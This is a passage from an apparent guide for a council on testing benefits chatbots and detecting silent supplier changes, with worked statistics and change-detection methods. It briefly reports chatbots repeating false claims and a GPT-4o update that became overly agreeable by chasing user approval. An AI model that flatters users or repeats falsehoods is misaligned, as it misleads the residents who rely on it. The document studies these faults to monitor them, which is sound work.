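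Daily repetition can reveal faults that a single round would probably miss. Suppose a public chatbot gives the wrong savings limit for a benefit on 7 days out of 70. A tester who asks on only one day will probably get the right answer, while one who asks every day will find the fault and know when it occurred. If the wrong days are scattered, the chatbot is probably giving one of two answers partly at random. If they are consecutive, something probably changed for that week, perhaps the model or a web page it relied on, because seven days chosen at random from 70 would be consecutive only about once in 19 million times.

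Daily testing also measures how long a chatbot takes to reflect a change. If a benefit rate changes on 1 April, a tester who asks only on 1 May learns whether the chatbot has the new rate by then. A daily tester can find that one chatbot took two days to give the new rate and another took four weeks, and can then estimate how many people may have seen the old one.

However, repeating questions does not make up for a narrow choice of them. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.6, those 1,540 answers would measure the chatbot's performance on similar questions about as precisely as single answers to 36 different questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead used a wide range of questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They tested six chatbots,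 including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting over 14 days in February 2026. Asking about 150 new questions a day is a good test of how chatbots handle fresh facts, but it does not show whether a chatbot's answer stays the same when a question is repeated.

Full Fact has published its questions and benchmark answers, so anyone can check whether they are fair, but chatbots with web search can now find the answers too. In an earlier trial, several models gave corrected answers after Full Fact published a fact check, often citing the article. That is good for users, but later rounds with the same 22 questions may overstate how well chatbots answer similar unpublished questions. Including a few unpublished questions in each round would show whether this is happening.

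### Who writes the questions, and how

Outside testers' results vary so much partly because they word their questions and access the chatbots differently. In its earlier trial, Full Fact started from false claims circulating online. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models through their APIs, both before and after the fact check appeared. In five months they identified 39 major errors, many of them about fake or wrongly captioned images. For example, several models said that an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window was real. One error in this count can cover up to four models that made the same mistake. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the trial provides useful examples but no error rate.

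Which? tests chatbots with the sort of questions its readers ask. In its money tests, from around the autumn of 2025, Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, both at 58%. ChatGPT described a savings product that doesn't exist and referred someone with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. On travel, Which? reported that Copilot wrongly stated that any cancelled or delayed flight qualifies for a full refund. At least one question contained a deliberate mistake. Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", and it gave advice without pointing out that the allowance was £20,000.

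NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, bases all its questions on claims it has already shown to be false. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The company also published each chatbot's score for the first time, having previously published only an average across chatbots.

The increase partly reflects the chatbots answering more questions. The EBU's study quotes another NewsGuard figure, that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. When they did answer, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than in the headline figures. If every response repeated the false claim, corrected it or declined to answer, the share of corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

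NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on average in January 2026. Each round uses ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the average. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but readers have to fill in a form to get the results.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, according to Huo (2026) in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. One question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", referred to a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot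 caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. These results do not show that chatbots improved between January and August, because the tests in those months used different false claims and different groups of chatbots.

A leading question like this one measures how a chatbot responds to someone who is already misinformed, not how often it gives wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, includes both kinds of question. ISD tested the default consumer models of six developers, including GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on American elections. For each of ten states, it asked 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial ones about disputed claims. It asked each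 question in English and Spanish, which makes 400 answers per model. Testers who use this design can and should report separate error rates for ordinary and adversarial questions, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each they included.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) used software to generate CitizenQuery-UK, a set of more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers, from the government website gov.uk. It tested 11 models for factual accuracy, answer length and how often they declined to answer. It found that the models, including small and open ones, were competitive with one another, but it also found high variance and "long tails", which it says undermine trust. Marking 22,000 answers by hand at three minutes each would take 1,100 hours per model, so a test of this size depends on automated scoring. Such a test can cover far more rules than Full Fact's 22 questions. However,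 a question generated from an official page is likely to use the page's own terms, and residents may not know the name of the benefit they need.

| Test | Source of the questions | Wording | What they tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and EBU, 2025 | Real searches by audiences | Neutral, with a request to use a broadcaster's sources | Free consumer products | Named |
| Full Fact trial, 2026 | Reporters, from claims they were checking | Neutral | Models through APIs | Named errors, no rate |
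| Which?, about autumn 2025 | Its own researchers | Everyday, at least one with a deliberate mistake | Consumer tools | Named |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Its own list of false claims | Built around a false claim | Ten chatbots | Pooled, then named for the first time |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | False stories from three countries | Built around a false claim, at least one leading | Six chatbots and four search engines | Chatbots compared with search engines |
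| ISD, September 2026 | Its own researchers, by state | 15 ordinary and five adversarial per state | Default consumer models | By model |
| ODI | Software, from gov.uk | Synthetic | 11 models | By model |

A council can combine the cheaper parts of these designs. Once a month, two officers could type 20 benefits questions into four public chatbots, using the free versions that most residents probably have. If it takes four minutes to ask each question and save and mark the answer, the 80 answers take just over five hours and cost £160. Because of Full Fact's finding about the four nations, half of the questions should leave out where the resident lives. If a chatbot keeps giving Scottish rules to people in England, the council can warn residents on its benefits page and tell the company that runs the chatbot.

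### Objections to outside tests

Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they used the study to call for regulation and more control over their content. Its foreword mentions that publishers are losing visitors to AI search. Broadcasters have the most obvious commercial interest in sourcing, the category that contributed most to the 45%. Full Fact, which recommends human fact-checkers over chatbots, has a similar interest, as do Which? and NewsGuard, which sell advice and data.

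The EBU study had some protection against bias. The questions came from the public, the criteria are published, and project teams checked every issue that a journalist had rated significant. That check guards against exaggeration but not against faults the journalists missed. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but it does not stop a journalist from being too hard on all four. The broadcasters could have tested for this by mixing in short answers written by their own staff in the same format. If the journalists had found significant issues in 20% of those, the assistants' 45% would need to be compared with that 20% rather than with zero.

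The broadcasters also began their prompts with a request that few people would type, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and this may have caused some of the errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as fact. It might not have used that programme without the request for Radio France material. The EBU replies that the assistants still used other sources and that raters did not mark them down for doing so, but the request could still have affected the answers. A fairer test would ask each question both with and without the request.

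Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, which may also have helped the assistants. Everyday users may therefore get answers based on fewer good sources than the answers in the study.

Raters can also recognise a product without seeing its name. Journalists in the study described Copilot's answers as short, and those from ChatGPT and Perplexity as long and full of headings. A rater who already distrusted a product could have marked it more harshly. This bias is a good reason to ignore the one-point gap between Copilot and ChatGPT, but a poor explanation for Gemini's 72% on sourcing, because anyone can check whether an answer contains a working link.

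AI companies most often object that the tester used the wrong model or reached it in the wrong way. Google told Full Fact that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel. OpenAI said that the API was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. These objections are fair, since two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation and API results do not reliably match those from the chat page. A chatbot that can't open a post may also be guessing what the picture shows, although ordinary users paste in links too.

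Google's other reply is weaker. After Full Fact contacted it, Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. By then Full Fact had published its fact checks, which had led several models to change their answers, so the retest does not show what Gemini's users would have seen when Full Fact first asked its questions. To settle the matter, a tester would have to test the claims on both the website and the API on the same day and save a screenshot of each answer.

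Products often change before a careful study appears. The broadcasters collected their answers by 10 June 2025, and EBU published the results on 21 October. By then the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the free version of Gemini still used 2.5 Flash, so this objection applied more to ChatGPT's score than to Gemini's. Publishing sooner would help, as would continuous testing like Full Fact's. Old results are still useful as a list of things to check. For example, Copilot once cited a 2006 article as evidence that a vaccine trial was under way, so a council can ask today's assistants about a benefit that changed years ago and check whether they also rely on outdated sources.

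### Why voters did not end up misinformed

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether these errors leave people who rely on assistants less well informed. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election. They found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information about politics or current affairs in the weeks before the election.

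The researchers then ran randomised trials in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or an internet search, and rated the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, all since replaced. On the subjects they had researched, both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search users. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade its users made no detectable difference to what they believed.

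The trial found no difference between chatbot and search users, but it could not rule out a modest one. On the researchers' statistical scale, researching a subject had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between the two groups was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction was too small to matter, and the interval extends beyond that on both sides. At the lower end of the interval, chatbot users would have gained roughly a third less than search users.

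The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. This is compatible with the broadcasters' finding that 45% of answers had a significant fault. The journalists checked single answers and counted faults such as a missing link, while the trials measured what people believed after a whole session in which they could ask follow-up questions. For example, a resident can learn the right savings limit from an answer that cites the wrong page.

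The trials also used statements from published policy material on long-running issues, while some of the broadcasters' questions were about events that had changed within weeks. The chatbots in the trials were older and, according to Luettgau and colleagues, lacked the web search that newer ones usually have. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well people learn breaking news from a chatbot.

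The broadcasters also counted the assistants' faults without comparing them with the faults in what people would have found by searching for themselves. Search users can land on an old page, misread it or give up. If they go wrong about as often as chatbot users, both groups can learn the same amount even though many chatbot answers contain errors. In the NPR test, search engines did worse than chatbots on false stories, which suggests that this comparison can matter a great deal.

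The comparison helps the council decide whether to steer residents towards a chatbot or away from it. It does not show which answers need correcting, because average knowledge can rise even if a few residents lose money through a wrong answer. The officers are more likely to find those faults by marking the answers.

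## Detecting changes made by the supplier

Marked answers show how a chatbot performed in the week it gave them. The software firm or the AI company can alter the chatbot the following week without changing its name or price. A supplier change is any alteration that a supplier makes to the model, its settings or the surrounding software, whether or not the supplier announces it. The council's contract can require notice of changes, but a supplier cannot warn the council about a fault it has not found, so the council needs its own way of detecting changes.

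### How a product changes under the same name

The most obvious change is to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with training that overemphasised users' immediate approval, and ChatGPT became unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026), so users could not tell which version they had.

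A supplier can also compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can alter its answers. It can also route some requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists both as things suppliers might do quietly, and outsiders can rarely confirm either. Routing can also go wrong by accident, as in 2025, when routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chishti and colleagues.

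Hidden instructions are the easiest part to change, because someone only has to edit a text file. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on the social network X ran on altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, and an xAI staff member attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

Fixing the model version in the contract prevents only some of these changes.

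| What changes | Possible effect on the council's chatbot | Does a fixed model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Better or worse answers on any subject | Yes, until the supplier retires the version |
| Compression | Slightly worse answers, perhaps only to hard questions | Only if the supplier treats a compressed copy as a new version |
| Routing | Some residents get answers from a weaker model | It should, but a fault can still misdirect requests |
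| Default settings | The model spends less effort on complicated cases | No, unless the software firm chooses the settings itself |
| Hidden instructions | A new word limit cuts off the emergency number | No |
| Software faults | The chatbot forgets what the resident said earlier | No |

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Much of the early worry about silent changes came from a July 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, both since replaced. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. In the first edition of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

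Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the paper had found a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors. The prime-number test contained only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried other numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost none prime, so neither was really checking whether a number was prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and 50% on a list that is half primes.

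The same mistake is easy to make with questions about benefits. If the right answer to every eligibility question in the council's test is "yes, you can claim", a chatbot that says yes to everybody will get full marks. If an update then makes it more cautious, its score will fall even if its advice has improved. The test set needs questions from people who qualify and from people who do not.

The critics' distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability matters less to somebody whose product has stopped working. A program that expects plain code will fail if the model adds formatting marks, however able the model is. But the distinction does affect the remedy, because the software firm can often restore an old behaviour by changing its instructions, whereas it needs to replace a model that can no longer work out a weekly income.

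The study is also a poor example of a silent change. Chishti and colleagues say the fall from 52% to 10% happened without a change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the two versions were explicitly different. A customer who had set their system to use the March version would have kept it for as long as OpenAI offered it.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, is a better-documented case. It combines the company's Claude models with its own instructions, settings and memory. From early March 2026, users complained that it had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

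| In force, 2026 | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium |
| 26 March to 10 April | The tool cleared old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the tool became forgetful and repetitive |
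| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited text between actions to 25 words, and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more | Less wordy answers | The quality of the code fell |

None of these changes affected the API, so anyone testing the same models through the API in March would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic admits that neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. The changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Even when staff tried the public version, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

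The company describes the bug as a corner case because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read this, and in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as the company's, he estimates that he does more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Customers can routinely use a system in ways that the supplier's testers rarely do. Residents also leave a chat to look for a payslip and come back later, so the council's test set should include several conversations that continue after a long pause.

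The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company reversed the change immediately. It has since promised to run broad tests on every change to the instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the same version as customers.

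Customers waited some time for this explanation. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong, then said it had announced the changes in its public change log, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. The company denies that it lacked transparency. A supplier can honestly report that it finds no fault and still be wrong, so the council should not close a complaint for that reason alone. It should send examples that the supplier can reproduce, including the question, answer, time and version. Anthropic says users who did this made the repairs possible.

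Nolan also quotes two outside measurements, neither of which shows how much worse the tool became. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and task completion rates. A single percentage covering three different things is hard to interpret. Another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Such small differences are hardly evidence of a decline, and they are differences between models, whereas the faults were in the software around the models.

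### What 6,852 session files could show

The most detailed complaint was based on a customer's own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo published the analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as an executive at the chip company AMD. The fullest record is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the logs of the user who posted it. It covers 234,760 actions, such as reading or editing a file, in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026.

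| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the tool had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are counts of what the tool did, so they are harder to dismiss than a feeling that it had become lazy. They are good evidence that it worked differently on this customer's projects in March than in early February, but not of what caused the difference. The number of files read for each edit had already more than halved by the middle period, most of which came before Anthropic's first change on 4 March. The weekly figure also fell from 21.8 to 5.2 within the early period, so that period was not a steady baseline. Most of the January logs, which might have provided a better one, were lost.

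The customer also changed how it used the tool, going from one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more, on more projects, in early March. Different work may need fewer files read for each edit, and someone supervising ten sessions may interrupt more often. One of the analysis's most striking figures is also weak evidence. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik wrote the script in response to the problem, adding each phrase after an incident.

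Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to the analysis on the forum Hacker News, under the name bcherny. He disputed its claim that the decline followed the hiding of the model's reasoning. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and may have misled Claude when it read the logs. He also said that on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, the tool began letting the model decide how long to think, a change missing from the table of faults above. Both that change and the new model could explain some of the early decline.

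Giving the old and new versions of a tool the same tasks shows whether a change in results comes from the tool or from the work. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, describes a user doing this with a different coding tool. Long tasks failed after an update, worked when the user went back to the previous version, failed again after a second update and worked after a second return. The model and prompts stayed the same. This is only one person's report, but the afternoon of testing gave better evidence of the cause than two months of logs. The council cannot reinstall last month's version of its chatbot, so it has to keep that month's questions and answers to compare with new ones.

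### Rerunning a fixed test set

Suppose the council saved the AI system's answers to 200 questions at launch, when 18 of them had faults. In September, staff ask the same 200 questions on the live page and find faults in 30 answers. They then compare the results question by question.

| | Right in September | Wrong in September |
|---|---|---|
| Right at launch | 164 | 18 |
| Wrong at launch | 6 | 12 |

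The 176 questions with the same result both times provide no evidence that the chatbot has got better or worse. The evidence is in the other 24. If nothing had changed, each of these would be as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (chance of 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses) = 2 × 190,051 / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.02

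Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. In most spreadsheets, the formula =2*BINOM.DIST(6,24,0.5,TRUE) gives the p-value. Comparing the two totals as if they came from unrelated sets of questions would give the council weaker evidence from the same marking, with a p-value of about 0.06, because that method doesn't use the pairing between answers to the same question.

Even if p is small, something other than the supplier may have caused the decline. The officers may have become stricter, so they should mix 50 of the saved launch answers, without dates, into the September batch. If they now fail more of those 50 than they did at launch, they are marking more strictly. Somebody at the council may also have edited a web page that the chatbot searches, so staff should check the page behind each of the 18 new faults before they ring the software firm. Marking 250 answers takes twelve and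 a half hours and costs £375.

The council should also run the test twice in the same week at launch, because some answers will switch by chance even when nothing has changed. If eight answers switch between those two runs and 24 switch in September, something has probably changed, even if 12 switch in each direction and p is therefore 1.

Small declines are hard to detect this way. A drop of three percentage points, about what Anthropic found in its broader evaluation, would be a net loss of six questions out of 200. If nine answers got worse and three got better, p would be about 0.15. The total can also improve while some answers get worse. Jessica Echterhoff and others, cited by Chishti and colleagues, call these cases "negative flips". Staff should therefore read every answer that has gone from right to wrong, whatever the total, because an answer that now leaves out the emergency number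 matters more than better spelling in ten others.

### Tracking output probabilities

Marking takes too long to do every day, but computer scientists have developed much cheaper tests that detect a change without judging any answers. One test, by Chauvin and colleagues, uses the probabilities that a model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text.

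The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the supplier's computers process several customers' requests together. The tester therefore collects a batch of replies in each of two periods, averages each token's log probability within each batch and measures how far the averages have moved:

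S = average over all tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

Suppose only two tokens appear. The first token's log probability falls from −0.5 to −0.9, so its probability falls from about 61% to 41%. The second token's log probability rises from −1.2 to −0.8. Both moved by 0.4, so S is 0.4. To test whether chance could explain this, a computer shuffles all the replies into two random batches many times and counts how often S is at least 0.4.

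In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question section of a benchmark every hour.

In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reported that they had monitored 189 endpoints (each one a model as served by a particular company) hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They did not monitor every endpoint for the whole period, and the overall rate was a little under one change per endpoint per year.

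Nobody has confirmed these changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The researchers set a high threshold to limit false alarms and asked some of the companies about the earlier changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were just 23% of those that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers' models.

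### B3IT and other tests that need only text

Some of the same researchers then developed a method that does not need probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, first released February 2026) describes the method, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

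Most APIs have a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, and for most prompts it gives the same first token every time. When two tokens are tied for most probable, tiny variations in the computers' arithmetic can decide which is chosen, so each appears some of the time. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears.

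A tester follows four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Ask each of the five 50 times, and record how often each answer appears.
3. Ask each of them three more times every day.
4. Raise an alarm if the answers move well away from the recorded pattern and stay there for several days.

The last step needs several prompts and several days because three replies are a tiny sample. A prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times on about one day in four. Five such prompts will all do so on the same day only about once in 1,000 days.

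Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. A customer who had not read the company's change log would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers. The other seven changes have no such direct confirmation. The researchers found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched.

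A third method checks whether companies that resell access to other companies' models are supplying the model they claim to. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from the model's official supplier, then compares them with 50 answers to each from the reseller. In tests on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method reliably distinguished nearly all of them. However, changed settings or hidden instructions could cause false alarms.

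| Method | What it needs | Who can run it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired rerun of 200 questions | Saved answers and the live page | Benefits officers | £375 a run, including 50 old answers |
| Probability tracking | An API that returns probabilities | A programmer | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| B3IT | An API with a temperature setting | A programmer | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Choice questions | An API and a trusted copy of the model | A programmer | Up to $0.05 a check, plus up to $1 for the reference answers |

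The costs given for the three automated methods exclude the programmer's time, which would be the main expense. Of the four methods, only the paired rerun can show whether residents are getting worse advice. The other three can raise an alarm after a repaired safety fault, a new type of computer chip or a bad update. They can also miss serious faults. They test an API, so they would have found nothing wrong during the Claude Code episode, and a one-word reply cannot show that a chatbot forgets the start of a long conversation.

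These tests are most useful as a cheap early warning. The software firm, which has programmers and access to the AI company's API, could run one every hour and tell the council when the result suggests a change. Officers would then rerun the 200 questions.

### The limits of fixed versions

A fixed version should at least keep the same weights, and evidence suggests it often does. Chauvin and colleagues tracked one of OpenAI's dated models, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

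The rest of the service is less stable. OpenAI's older API attaches a code to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending the same request each time. The four dated versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any version's answers. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code means. A new code may reflect different hardware that gives the same answers, so the variation is not evidence that the chatbots' behaviour changed. A council therefore cannot use the code to prove that it is still using the system it tested.

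Suppliers also retire fixed versions. The longer the council stays on one, the more will have changed when it has to move, and the more it will have to test at once.

### Testing an update before accepting it

In April 2026 Chishti and colleagues proposed that deployers decide whether to accept or refuse each new version. "Production contracts", which are not legal contracts, are written rules for how the system must behave. Tests grouped by type of risk check whether the system follows those rules, and "compatibility gates" block any update that breaks one. In their example, a tool that writes software must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every data file correctly and produce no security faults. A high score in one category cannot make up for a failure in another.

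The council already has most of what it needs. Its claims and pass marks serve as the rules, and its five groups of questions as the risk categories. When the software firm offers a new model, staff put the 200 questions to the old and new versions in the same week, using a test copy for the new one. They ask the 50 urgent and out-of-scope questions four more times on the new version. Marking these 600 answers takes 30 hours and costs £900. The council could then apply these rules:

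| Result for the new version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any critical fault in the 250 urgent and out-of-scope answers | Refuse |
| More than 6 serious or critical faults in the 150 everyday answers | Refuse |
| Significantly more answers got worse than got better | Hold until the firm explains or repairs them |
| A few answers got worse, none seriously | Accept, and send the firm the examples |

There is little evidence that such gates work. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 programming prompts and tried them by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, running each prompt three to five times. Results varied most between models on tasks that required an exact data format and stayed fairly stable on database and login tasks, which supports scoring each category separately. But most of the comparisons were between openly different models, some of different sizes, and no organisation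 used the gates to decide on a real update. One function passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a hint of a silent change. Identical prompts also gave varying results, so chance could explain the failure. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was exploratory and that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

A gate can fail, as Anthropic's word limit shows. The company ran tests for weeks and still released the change because the tests were too narrow. A gate also works only on updates that the supplier offers in advance, so it would not have stopped the memory bug, which arrived inside a routine improvement.

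The council can test its gate by asking the software firm to make a bad update to the test copy on purpose. The firm could limit replies to 25 words or replace this year's savings limit with last year's, without telling the markers. If the wrong savings limit spoils five answers and improves none, p is about 0.06, so a council that looked only for significant results would let the update through, but officers who read the five answers would see the same wrong figure in each.

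## Detecting changes in users, cases and outcomes

A chatbot can start giving wrong advice to a larger share of residents even if its model, instructions and search stay the same. Suppose a factory closes in October and 300 people lose their jobs. Residents who might have asked when a payment would arrive now ask whether redundancy money counts as savings. The chatbot would have answered that question just as badly in May, but hardly anybody asked it then.

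Rules and consequences can also change. The table compares the chatbot with a tool that predicts which council tenants will fall behind with their rent.

| What changes | Benefits chatbot | Rent arrears predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The people or questions (input drift) | More residents ask about redundancy | More tenants have insecure jobs |
| The facts or rules | The savings limit changes in April | The council changes its definition of arrears |
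| The link between inputs and outcomes | Residents stop ringing to confirm an answer, so each mistake costs more of them money | Energy bills rise, so tenants on a given income fall behind more often |

Because the council's 200 questions stay the same from one test to the next, they can reveal a supplier change but not a change in what residents ask. If residents start asking about redundancy and none of the 200 questions mentions it, the October score will match the one from May. The test can also miss a new rule. If staff update neither the web page nor the question card in April, the chatbot will quote last year's limit and the marker will mark it correct.

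Staff therefore also need to mark a random sample of live conversations against the current rules. Marking 100 a week at three minutes each takes five hours and costs £150. The fixed test still helps to find the cause of a problem. If live answers get worse while the fixed test score holds steady, the cause is more likely to be a change in the questions or the rules than a change by the supplier. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that users adapt their prompts and expectations as they get used to a new model, so the questions can change even if the same residents are asking them.

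### Measuring a change in the questions

Banks have dealt with input drift for a long time. A bank may have to wait a year to find out how many new borrowers default, so in the meantime it checks whether they resemble the customers whose records it used to build its scoring model. The usual measure is the population stability index:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

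Here ln is the natural logarithm. The council can apply the index to the topics of its conversations.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council tax reduction | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.0535 |
| Housing benefit | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Hardship payments | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.14 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one and anything higher means a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain that these thresholds are rules of thumb that ignore sample size and the number of groups. If staff sort 100 conversations into ten equally common topics, the index will exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time, compared with less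 than 1% of the time for the three topics above.

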